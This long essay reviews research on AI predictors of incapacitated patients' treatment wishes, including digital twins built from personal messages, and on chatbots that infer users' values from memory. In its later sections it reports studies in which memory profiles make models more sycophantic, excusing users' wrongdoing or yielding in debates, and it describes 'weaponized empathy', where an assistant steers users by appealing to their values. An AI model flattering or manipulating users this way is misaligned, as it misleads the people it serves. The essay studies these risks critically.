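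To test surrogates' accuracy, researchers ask people who can still make their own decisions what they would want in an imagined situation, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake up, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that surrogates were right about 68% of the time across 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and doctors did worse than either.

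Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help in those studies, but the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies in which agreement between surrogates and patients ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In some of them, surrogates who had heard the patient discuss their wishes predicted better.

Surrogates may partly be reporting their own values. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which surrogates' values, and their assumptions about life with dementia, seemed to affect their recommendations for patients who had it. Surrogates could also do worse in real decisions than in the tests, since few people reason at their best when a parent is dying.

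### From surveys to a digital twin

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a crude rule based on American opinion polls. The rule uses no information about the patient except her prognosis, and predicts that she wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

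In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their age, education, religion and similar characteristics, and about what treatment they would want in various situations. If a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer developed a chest infection and could not speak for herself, the software would use the answers of similar people to estimate whether she would want intensive care.

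Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the estimate. It could inform the discussion between doctors and family, determine the treatment unless the surrogate objected, or determine the treatment unless there was a compelling reason to think the estimate wrong. The choice among these uses matters as much as the software's accuracy. A daughter who knows that her mother was unusual can easily correct the estimate when it is only one topic of discussion, but under the third arrangement she would have to prove that her mother was unusual.

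Brian Earp and his co-authors proposed a personalised version, the P4, in 2024. They would fine-tune a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and interviews, to create a "digital psychological twin" that doctors could consult about treatments. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) respond to the idea's many critics. They acknowledge that nobody has yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype, though some of them are working on one.

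### Tests so far

The nearest thing to a working predictor comes from a team that includes two of those critics. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to build three models that predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in hospital records, and a third also used richer information about the person's preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted people's answers better than their partners did.

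This is a good result for a first attempt, but it covers only one question about one treatment. The study also used personal information from a survey rather than years of emails, so it did not test a digital twin.

Other researchers have tested language models on invented patients whose choices they generated from real survey data. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 a sample of 28 choices by each of 50 invented cancer patients and asked it to predict 20 more. It was right 70.5% of the time, but only 53% of the time when the sample had five choices, which is barely better than chance.

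A second study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng et al., 2026), used 605 invented patients choosing between donor kidneys. GPT-4 predicted 75.5% of choices after seeing one earlier choice by the patient and 80.0% after seeing five. Since a single choice gives little information about a patient, much of GPT-4's success may have come from predicting what most patients would prefer. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

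Real people's choices have been harder for language models to learn from examples. Dickerson and colleagues gave several models 20 of a person's decisions about who should get a kidney, but this hardly improved their predictions of the person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions predicted 82% of the others correctly when respondents had to choose one of the patients. The examples evidently contained enough information, but the language models did not use it. This somewhat supports Earp's plan to train a model on a person's data instead of just showing it the data, although deciding who gets a kidney is different from deciding about one's own treatment.

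Earp and colleagues put more weight on an experiment in which language models imitated 1,052 people, using long interviews about their lives. The models matched people's answers to a general social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. That is impressive, but the models' raw accuracy depends on how consistent the people were. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, the models would match 68% (0.85 × 0.80), the same as the figure for surrogates. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that those models could process the whole interview at once, whereas a patient's lifetime of messages would probably be too long for that.

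Surveys suggest that patients like the idea of preference predictors more than doctors do, though none of the people surveyed had used one. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) summarise three surveys in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*. Of 1,169 people who imagined losing capacity in a car accident, 78.9% wanted a predictor to contribute to the decision and 15.2% did not. Of 26 people who had acted as surrogates, 21 were in favour, while some worried that hospitals would use predictors to avoid expensive treatment. German doctors, whose views appear in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, were more hesitant. They feared that the software's predictions could not be explained and would not reflect what was individual about a patient, although they thought it might reduce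 bias and save time.

### What 70% accuracy can hide

If 700 of 1,000 patients would want a treatment and 300 would refuse it, a program that always answers "yes" is right 70% of the time. It uses no information about individual patients and is wrong about all 300 who would refuse. The table compares it with two other programs with the same accuracy.

| Program | Correct about the 700 who want treatment | Correct about the 300 who refuse | Treated against their wishes | Denied treatment they wanted |
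|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 700 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Leans towards "yes" | 600 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Equally good with both groups | 490 | 210 | 90 | 210 |

Which program is best depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the treatment is antibiotics for a curable infection, the 210 patients in the last row may die although they wanted to live. CPR is much less likely to save a patient. In Switzerland, fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds who receive CPR outside hospital survive to go home, so withholding it from 210 people of that age would result in fewer than 17 preventable deaths, while sparing 210 others a resuscitation attempt they did not want. Doctors would disagree about whether that exchange is acceptable, and the accuracy figure can't settle the question.

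The Swiss prototype should be compared with a program that always predicts that the patient would want CPR. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) reports that 65.2% of people aged 58 and over wanted CPR in a slightly different sample from the same survey. If the proportion was similar among Starke's participants, the prototype's best score was only about five percentage points higher than that program's would have been.

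The same doubt applies to the comparison between surrogates and the crude rule. The rule follows majority opinion, so it will be wrong about nearly everyone who wants to stay alive in a permanent coma. In one American survey, 75% of people said they would not want to be kept alive in that state, but a sizeable minority might. Surrogates with the same overall accuracy as the rule may have been right about some of these patients and wrong about some who shared the majority view. Patients with unusual wishes have the most to gain from somebody who knows them, so a fair test would report accuracy separately for patients who want treatment, patients who refuse it, and religious and cultural minorities.

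A predictor should also report how confident it is, not just answer "yes" or "no". A family learns almost nothing from an estimate of 55%, but a good deal from one of 95%, provided that the software is right in 95% of the cases where it gives that estimate.

### Predicting a choice that rests on a mistake

Even a program that predicted people's answers perfectly could mislead doctors, because those answers may rest on mistaken beliefs about survival. Meier and colleagues asked respondents how likely a 70-year-old in Switzerland is to survive CPR outside hospital. Only 9.3% chose the correct range, 0 to 25%, and they were 18 percentage points more likely than the others to refuse CPR for themselves. This does not prove that the knowledge changed their minds, but in earlier studies where patients learned the real chances before being asked, most did not want CPR.

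A man who says he wants CPR may value staying alive whatever the consequences, or he may wrongly believe that CPR usually works, as it does on television. Software trained on such answers will learn the false belief along with the value. The aim of substituted judgment is to decide as the patient would in the actual circumstances, so it seems reasonable to ask what he would decide if he knew the survival rate.

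Earp and colleagues accept a version of this point from another critic. They want to predict which treatment fits a patient's deeper values, rather than what she would have said. In their example, a morbid fear of needles made a patient unable to agree to an intravenous drug. They think doctors should not withhold the drug for that reason once she is unconscious.

This is sensible, but it makes the software much harder to test. The tests compare predictions with the answers people give, including answers shaped by fear or mistakes. If the program predicts that a patient would accept the drug and she says she wouldn't, the prediction may reflect her deeper value or may be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem of separating what people want from their errors in pursuing it. A tool that can be used to dismiss a patient's stated refusals is also dangerous, so whoever says that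 a refusal came only from fear should bear the burden of proof.

Doctors also can't check a prediction afterwards, because the patient may die if they withhold treatment, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unexpectedly changed their preferences about end-of-life care. Earp and colleagues reply that surrogates face the same difficulty. They suggest testing predictors on people who are close to losing capacity but can still answer, which seems the best available test.

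### Whether a correct guess respects the patient

Suppose a 70-year-old man with advanced Alzheimer's disease has pneumonia, and 90% of men with his background say they would refuse antibiotics in that condition. Rid and Wendler's predictor concludes that he would refuse too, so the doctors withhold the antibiotics. Even if the prediction is correct, critics of the predictor argue that the doctors have failed to respect his autonomy, because nothing about him as an individual entered the decision. He may have had religious reasons or been thinking of his children, and the prediction would have been the same if he had been one of the other 10%. Courts are similarly reluctant to convict someone of entering a stadium without a ticket just because 90% of the crowd did so.

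Defenders reply that surrogates generalise too. A son who says that his father was a proud man and would hate to live like this may be relying on his ideas about proud old men, or on his own horror of dementia. People rarely think this violates the father's autonomy. Earp and colleagues add that knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma is useful even if nobody knows his reasons.

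The reply shows that generalising is not wrong in itself, but some evidence is still more closely tied to the person. If the father had held different views, the son's memory of him refusing antibiotics for the grandfather would probably be different, while the survey figure would be the same. This is a good reason to put personal evidence first and to use group statistics when there is none. Patients without relatives would benefit most from the statistics, since the alternative may be a doctor's hunch.

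A more fundamental objection applies even if the evidence about the patient is perfect. The bioethicist Marco Annoni argues that respecting autonomy requires the patient to have made a decision, and that inclinations in her emails are not decisions. Funer and Hempeler make a similar point, drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who hold that an advance directive is an act and not just evidence of what the patient wants.

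Earp and colleagues have rightly conceded that respect for autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences and comes in degrees. This limits what a predictor may do. It can give a surrogate better evidence, but it can't consent for the patient. It should never override a valid directive, however confidently it predicts that the patient would have changed her mind.

Annoni's objection also applies to most surrogates, since their guesses aren't the patient's decisions either. It doesn't apply to a surrogate the patient has chosen. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that most patients want their loved ones to decide for them, and that this wish is especially strong in marginalised groups, including African Americans. A woman may reasonably prefer her daughter's judgment to a more accurate machine's because she trusts her daughter or wants her to have a say.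 Shalowitz and colleagues had already suggested letting people state in their directives whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to decide.

Substituted judgment depends on a patient's earlier settled views, which makes it hard to apply to children. Wilkinson and colleagues describe Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure who refused a transplant, a case based on that of a British girl who later changed her mind and was glad she did. An adult in a coma once had settled views, which a program could try to reconstruct. Hannah had not yet reached the stage at which the law would simply follow her wishes, so she had no earlier autonomous views to reconstruct. A prediction of what she would think at 18 might help to show what was good for her, but not what she had decided. The treatment might also help to produce the attitude the program predicted, just as a recommendation feed can create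 the interests it is meant to detect.

In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose also using predictions to help judge what is in adults' best interests. What people want is usually some evidence of what is good for them, so a prediction may be useful even to those who agree with Annoni.

### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani accepts that personal evidence matters but argues that the P4 is a poor way to use it. If a patient's messages reveal what she would want, people can read them, so the P4 is unnecessary. If the messages don't reveal this, the model will fall back on patterns from its original training and still produce an answer that sounds personal. That answer is unhelpful, and it is worse than a demographic predictor's because the family may not realise that it rests on what other people think. Starke and Jox raised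 the same concern about a tuned model reverting to majority views in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024).

Her main example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. With life support she might survive, but she would be completely paralysed. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that regards withdrawing life support from paralysed people as a sin, and she often said she agreed. She had recently told a close friend that she had doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A model trained on all her messages would probably learn the view she expressed most often. It would lose information a careful reader would look for, such as when she wrote each message, to whom, and whether she was joking.

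Marchegiani would instead have software search the messages and show the relevant ones word for word, with dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose treatment. The family and doctors would then interpret them. This would make it much easier to spot a mistake, and if the search found nothing, they would know they had no evidence from the messages of what the patient would have wanted.

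Her dilemma is less convincing when the evidence consists of many small clues. Alice may never have mentioned life support but may have written hundreds of messages about pain, independence, her children and the risks she took while climbing. No single message settles what she would have wanted, and a relative who reads 40 of them still has to combine them. Research on surrogates shows that people are not very good at this. A program might be better, but nobody has yet shown that.

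The two approaches can also work together. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that supports its prediction by citing a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. The model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but the family can check that the email exists and judge how strongly it supports the prediction. A prediction without such evidence should carry a clear warning that it reflects what similar people want.

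Showing the original messages intrudes on privacy, as Marchegiani acknowledges. A search for Alice's views on life support could reveal her religious doubts to the relatives she hid them from, or expose an affair or a friend's secrets. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first. European data protection law gives special protection to information about religion and health, and most people would want some say over it even if the law gave them none.

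### What people post

Critics are particularly wary of social media. People post the version of their lives they want others to see, and what they say publicly about dying may reflect fear of disapproval more than conviction. Posts may also vary with their audience, as the chat profiles did in the study by Koo and colleagues.

Earp and colleagues reply that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss their wishes with a doctor, for example by stressing family and religion over personal freedom. They cite research in which some people found it easier to express their "true self" online. Those people posted more often and more emotionally, so software might be able to identify them.

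The comparison with doctors is only partly fair. A patient who talks to her doctor about resuscitation knows the purpose of the conversation and can ask questions, while someone who shares an article about a miraculous recovery isn't giving medical instructions. Identifying sincere people by how much they post would also be risky, because someone can be good at writing emotional posts without being sincere. Earp and colleagues would let people decide in advance which data the software may use, including whether it may use social media. For patients who never made that choice, they would allow a surrogate to consent, or limit the software to public material. Public posts raise fewer privacy problems but are probably the least reliable evidence.

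### The burden on families

Surrogates often suffer from stress and guilt, and doubt their decisions long afterward. A prediction might reassure a son that stopping treatment is what his mother wanted and that the decision does not rest on him alone. Earp and colleagues think it could especially help adult children who have always deferred to a domineering parent and must suddenly take charge.

It could equally make things worse. If the software predicts that the mother would want to live and the son believes she wouldn't, he may feel that he has to justify disagreeing with the software. Earp and colleagues answer that families already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, and could choose not to see the prediction. They also see an advantage in such disagreements, which might reveal that a relative is thinking of money or of his own feelings.

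Letting families decline to see a prediction protects them less than it seems to, because a son who declines may wonder for years what it would have been. Efforts to help families can also fail. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes a trial of meetings that offered information and emotional support to families of critically ill patients. The meetings did not reduce anxiety or depression, and may have increased symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Researchers should therefore test the effect of predictors on families directly, and include families who disagreed with the prediction they received.

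*Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that pursuing ever more personal predictions neglects the setting, the passage of time and relationships. After a severe brain injury, for instance, the patient's outlook may change from day to day, and the family needs help with a series of decisions.

### Where families decide

Substituted judgment assumes that the patient's own wishes should determine treatment. In China and many other places, relatives traditionally have a much larger role in decisions about serious illness, sometimes even when the patient is awake. Some Chinese researchers have called for language models that incorporate local medical knowledge and are adapted to the local language and culture, and Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion. Such a model might predict Chinese patients' treatment choices more accurately, but it would still treat the patient's choice as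 decisive, which some families would dispute.

One solution is to ask not only what the patient would choose, but also who the patient would want to make the decision. A man who would refuse a ventilator may care more that his children reach an agreement they can live with. If he would have left the decision to them, following their judgment respects his autonomy, even if they choose the ventilator.

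However, hospitals should not assume this of every Chinese patient. Doing so would rely on another group statistic and fail patients who disagree with their families, like the dissenters Okin wanted governments to consult. A woman who moved to another city to escape her brothers' control may not want them at her bedside. Her messages may show this better than any survey of her culture, and asking her directly while she was well would have been better still.

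### A directive the patient can edit

Several commentators have suggested using the P4 before people lose capacity. The software would draft an advance directive from what it has inferred, and the person would correct and approve it, perhaps with her family. Earp and colleagues are open to the idea. Funer and Hempeler think at least as much effort should go into digital help with directives as into predicting preferences.

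Showing patients their inferred values while they can still correct them is a better use of those values than asking a digital twin about an unconscious patient. Alice could have read that she opposed withdrawing life support and replied that she was no longer sure. Any sentence she approved would have been her own instruction, however the software arrived at it. The software could also have told her how rarely CPR succeeds before asking whether she wanted it. The National University of Singapore is developing the P4 along related lines, as a "patient co-pilot" that uses imagined scenarios to learn how someone's priorities change with the circumstances (*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*).

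People might approve whatever the draft contains. Most people accept default settings, and a fluent description of one's deepest values is hard to dispute at the end of a long appointment. Some of Koo's volunteers revised their view of themselves after seeing a chart. If Alice signed the draft without thinking, doctors would treat the software's guess as binding, which is worse than giving them a guess labelled as one.

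Good design could reduce this risk. The software could ask for her own answer before showing its prediction, quote the messages behind each sentence, and offer "I don't know" and "let my sister decide" as answers. It could sometimes present the case for the opposite choice. Her corrections would also show how often the predictions are wrong, but only if she read the predictions carefully.

Advance directives have a disappointing record, which is why Rid and Wendler looked for an alternative. After decades of campaigns, only a minority of people have written one, and Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes care more likely to match patients' goals. A draft would save people from starting with a blank page, but it would not make them think about death, and it would go out of date like any other directive. Software could at least prompt people to review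 it after a new diagnosis, when their views are most likely to change.

No advance directive can cover every situation. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues used 50 simulated patients to test whether language models could apply patients' recorded values to decisions in intensive care. Earp and colleagues describe the recommendations as medically reasonable. An inference from a record of values that the patient had approved would have a much firmer basis than one from her old posts.

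Many people, including most young victims of road accidents, will arrive in hospital without having approved a directive. A surrogate who has the patient's relevant messages and a prediction with its uncertainty stated would probably judge what the patient wanted better than a surrogate alone, though tests on real patients and families would need to confirm this. If the software had prepared a directive that the patient never opened, doctors should give it no more weight than any other prediction.

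## Assistants that infer a user's values from conversation

The P4 would reconstruct a patient's values from old messages after she can no longer speak. A chatbot with a memory can infer its user's values while the user is well and able to dispute the inferences. People ask chatbots for advice about jobs, money and marriages, so an assistant that remembers these conversations has plenty of evidence about what they value, and the profile it builds could affect every later answer.

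### From chats to a profile

Companies publish little about how their assistants' memories work, but researchers have built comparable systems. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each user's chats in chunks of 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and extract the important details into a memory profile. They then gave the model this profile with each new question and told it to personalise its answer. Other systems store separate notes and retrieve those that resemble the question.

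A list of facts about someone is not yet a list of values. One way to get from the first to the second is to have the model fill in a values questionnaire on the user's behalf, citing evidence from the chats. The assistant must then work out which values matter for a particular question, since a love of tradition is irrelevant to someone who wants to convert a file. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, do this with a simple product:

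s = u · r

Here u is how important a value is to the user compared with her own average, so it is negative for values she ranks below that average. The relevance r is 1 if the question clearly involves the value, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. The two values with the highest products guide the answer. The software also prompts the model to give less weight to one or two relevant values with a negative u.

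Suppose that Ruth's husband controls all their money and gives her an allowance. Her sister has offered her a part-time job, her husband is against it, and Ruth asks an assistant how to turn the offer down kindly. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Value | Importance to Ruth (u) | Relevance (r) | Product (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not upsetting others | +1.0 | 1 | +1.0 |
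| Tradition | +1.2 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Personal security | +0.2 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Freedom to decide what to do | −1.1 | 1 | −1.1 |

The assistant would base its answer on tradition and the wish not to upset anyone, and play down Ruth's freedom to decide. It would leave out her security, which ranks third and may depend on having some money of her own. The calculation relies on the profile, so it matters how accurately a model can infer one.

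### A month of chats with Day

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested this with 20 people in their twenties, whom the researchers recruited through their own contacts. The participants came from 15 cultural backgrounds and chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4. It was instructed to talk like a good friend, and the instructions did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages, on subjects including rodeos and guilt about a PhD.

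The study measured values with Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it important to be wealthy, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person from 1 to 6. Three items measure each of 19 values. Participants completed the questionnaire themselves, and a model then answered it for them based on their chats.

The model gave exactly the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time, though two people who picked each answer at random with equal probability would be within one point of each other 44% of the time. The table shows some of the best and worst results. The last column gives weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when the answers match no better than chance and 1 when they match perfectly.

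| Value | Same answer | Within one point | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Caring for people close to one | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Freedom of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Public image | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |

The model's predictions for freedom of thought were usually close but no better than chance. Most of these young, educated people probably rated it highly, so a model could come close by giving everyone a high score, without learning how they differed.

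The model generally overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Yun and colleagues think it probably inherited this tendency from its training data. Longer chats would not necessarily correct it, and the error could be larger for people with traditional values, who may have been under-represented in the study.

Other errors came from what people had or hadn't mentioned. One man rated himself 5 on wanting his country to be secure and stable, but the model gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up. Another participant rated himself 5 for wealth but got a 2, partly because he had told Day about a cheap kebab. The model treated one woman's shyness as concern for her reputation, giving her the highest score for wanting to avoid being shamed by others after she said she lived "as if I'm embarrassed to exist". She gave herself a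 3 and said she didn't much care what other people thought.

Participants also complained that the model missed cultural nuance. When it wrote in the voice of an Italian speaker, it produced a slang phrase she said she would never use. The questionnaire had cultural problems too. A Korean participant preferred the model's version of her values to her own answers, because she thought Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale. Another hesitated over "secure and stable" because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that Schwartz's list may impose Western academic categories, so closer agreement with the questionnaire would not always mean a better understanding of the person.

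When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and 5 preferred the model's. In another blind test, they rated from 0 to 100% how much answers to questions about wealth, community and their personal lives sounded like them. Answers based on a month of their chats averaged 77%, answers based only on their 19 questionnaire scores 73%, and answers based on random values 51%. The small difference between the first two may partly reflect the model's imitation of people's style.

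At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, while only 7 thought it can have them. Some of the 13 may have believed this from the start. Their agreement is also weak evidence that the profiles were accurate, because reading the model's explanations could lead people to abandon their own answers. One man had rated national security 5, but after reading why the model had given him a 2, he decided the model was right because he never thought about the subject. But people can value security without thinking about it, especially if they have always had it.

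### Fitting the answer to the profile

Yun and colleagues did not test whether an inferred profile improves advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested that step, using profiles from questionnaires instead of chats. They took 152 widely differing profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. A language model then rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed the relevant values, and the researchers correlated the order of these ratings with the order of the user's own priorities, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

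| Information or training given to the model | Correlation with the user's priorities |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and politics | 0.133 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 |
| Only the most relevant values | 0.372 |
| The most relevant values, plus extra training on each value | 0.522 |

Knowing which groups a user belonged to was almost useless, which is a good reason to adapt to individuals rather than groups. Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying the whole profile. The main tests used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the first four methods ranked in the same order on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

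The models' advice matched users' priorities best when users cared most about values such as concern for others and tolerance, and worst when they prioritized power, status, achievement or wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' cautious and considerate defaults are responsible. Some mismatch may be welcome if a user wants to dominate other people, but there is nothing wrong with wanting a promotion, and an ambitious user may get advice better suited to someone with different values.

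The effect was also smaller when people judged the answers than when the software did. The 51 people who read some of the answers rated the intended values at 4.62 in the personalised versions and 4.44 in the ordinary ones, on a scale from 1 to 6. These answers used the method in the fourth row, without extra training.

The experiment also did not show that the advice was better. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose not to ask users whether an answer reflected their values, because people might confuse this with other qualities they liked. Their measure would therefore give a high score to advice that fully expressed a user's priorities, even if following it did her serious harm.

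### What the user can gain

The simplest reason to adapt to individuals is respect. If an assistant gives everyone the same advice about whether to move abroad or stay near ageing parents, it applies its developer's priorities to people who never accepted them. Using a profile of one person also avoids a problem with using national surveys, where following the majority means overriding a minority.

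Advice often depends on what the user cares about. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests to a chatbot, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a conflict between values in a quarter of the requests for personal advice. Two women with the same job offer may be right to choose differently if one puts adventure first and the other puts her family first. A good friend would know their priorities, but an assistant without a profile would have to ask or guess.

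A profile can also help people understand themselves if they can see and correct it. One of Day's users scored high on caring for nature in the questionnaire, but the model gave her a 2. She replied that she did care but did little about it, a distinction the questionnaire had not made her think about. The man who changed his mind about national security also noticed that his messages showed a wish to be rich, which he had talked himself out of when he chose to do a PhD.

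His two discoveries are hard to tell apart because in both, the model contradicted his account of himself and he accepted its version, as some of Koo's volunteers did after looking at their charts. Showing users the evidence makes such errors easier to catch, because he could have seen that his low score for security was based on his not having mentioned it. To slow users down before they accept an inference, Yun and colleagues suggest safeguards much like those for a drafted advance directive, such as giving reasons against each inference as well as for it.

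### Memory and agreement

An assistant that can infer a user's values can also infer what the user would like to hear, and Jain and colleagues tested whether this makes models more sycophantic. They recorded two weeks of ordinary chatbot use by 38 American students, who made an average of 90 queries each. They then gave several models ten accounts of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". The accounts came from the Reddit forum that had supplied some of Delphi's material, and Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all ten.

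An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often the models gave such answers without information about the user, and the estimated change in percentage points when they received the user's chats or a memory profile based on those chats.

| Model | No context | With the user's chats | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
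| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have excused the user in about three-quarters of cases. The researchers suspect that the instruction to personalise mattered more than the information about the user, since the full chats had a much smaller effect on most models. Some models became more agreeable after receiving long conversations unrelated to the user.

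The test judged the models' answers against the opinions of Reddit users, who can be wrong. Someone whose values differ from theirs might deserve a different verdict, and the test would count that verdict as sycophancy. But the test was lenient, because a single mild criticism was enough to pass. Models that had a profile of the student withheld all criticism more often, and it is unlikely that so many more of the students were blameless.

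The researchers also asked two of the models to explain political issues. The explanations moved closer to the user's views only when the model had worked out what those views were.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) included moral and social dilemmas written to push the model to side with the user. On a scale where 100 means the model fully resisted, GPT-4o-mini scored 83 without a memory system and between 43 and 51 with one, depending on the system. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 88 to between 56 and 67. The systems often retrieved notes unrelated to the question, and the models then gave these notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering the notes helped somewhat but often made useful personalisation worse.

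The evidence is mixed. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models short descriptions of invented users, including their age, education and personality. When the models answered 250 requests for personal advice, the personalised replies were usually warmer and more hesitant, but also more likely to challenge how the user had described the problem. A second model compared each personalised reply with the unpersonalised version and judged the personalised one more accepting of the user's description only 26.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. On Reddit conflicts like those Jain and colleagues used, personalisation did not change how much blame the models gave the user.

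Part of the explanation may be that Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models to use the descriptions. Models may also flatter users less when given random traits than when given two weeks of someone's real concerns. Kelley and Riedl's results, along with those for GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models Jain and colleagues tested, suggest that personalisation does not inevitably lead to sycophancy. Newer models have replaced all the ones in these experiments, so the exact percentages are already dated, but developers can repeat the tests.

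The same models gave way more easily in debates. When a user said he strongly disagreed, the reply was more open to his position in 72.6% of comparisons if the model had a description of him. Kelley and Riedl tested one model further and found that the user's demographic details alone produced this effect, but the same amount of neutral text did not. In longer debates, a description alone did not make a model abandon its position more often, but arguments based on personal experience did.

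Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 Americans and had most of them debate a topic, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS, with a chatbot that started on the opposite side. On a five-point scale, the chatbot's position moved by an average of 1.19 points, or 1.48 if it had information about the person. People's opinions moved by 0.87 points with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one, not much more than the 0.75 among those who only read an opposing statement. Participants did not find the personalised chatbot significantly more sycophantic than the standard one, so they may not notice when an assistant gives way to them.

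Kelley and Riedl argue that personalisation should ideally change how a model speaks and not what it treats as true. This rule works well for facts and for judging whether an argument works, but it is too strict for advice, since people with different priorities may need different recommendations. An assistant can reasonably tell an adventurous user to take a job abroad and a family-minded one to refuse it, but it should give both the same account of the salary and the risks.

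### Persuasion through a person's own values

An assistant can also use a profile to change what a user does. Yun and colleagues call this danger "weaponized empathy", meaning responses that sound caring and understanding but are meant to steer the user or extract information. For example, an assistant could tell a devoted father that responsible parents buy a certain insurance policy, and tell his ambitious colleague that successful people buy it. Each pitch would appeal to the customer's values, but the policy could be bad for both people.

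Some evidence from human debates suggests that shared values help persuade people. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit anyone who changes their mind. The values expressed in the first exchange did not predict success. By the end of the conversation, however, a one-standard-deviation wider gap between the two people's values was associated with odds of success about a third lower. Successful commenters did not stray unusually far from the values they expressed elsewhere, so they may have emphasised the ones they shared with the other person.

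This does not prove that appealing to values changed people's minds. People who are already starting to agree may begin to echo the other person's values, and successful conversations were longer, which gave both sides more time to express shared values. The persuaders were also human. In the debates about topics such as GPS tracking, a chatbot with personal information barely changed people's opinions, although it had only about ten minutes and openly took the other side. An assistant that someone has trusted for a year might have more influence, and the user might not notice it.

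Yun and colleagues argue that people evolved ways to detect one another's motives, but that these fail when the persuader is text on a screen. This probably overstates how well people detect deceit. In a 2006 review of more than 200 studies, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people distinguished lies from truths only 54% of the time. The stronger reason for concern is that one company can hold millions of people's private conversations and test which appeals work on each person, which no human salesman can do.

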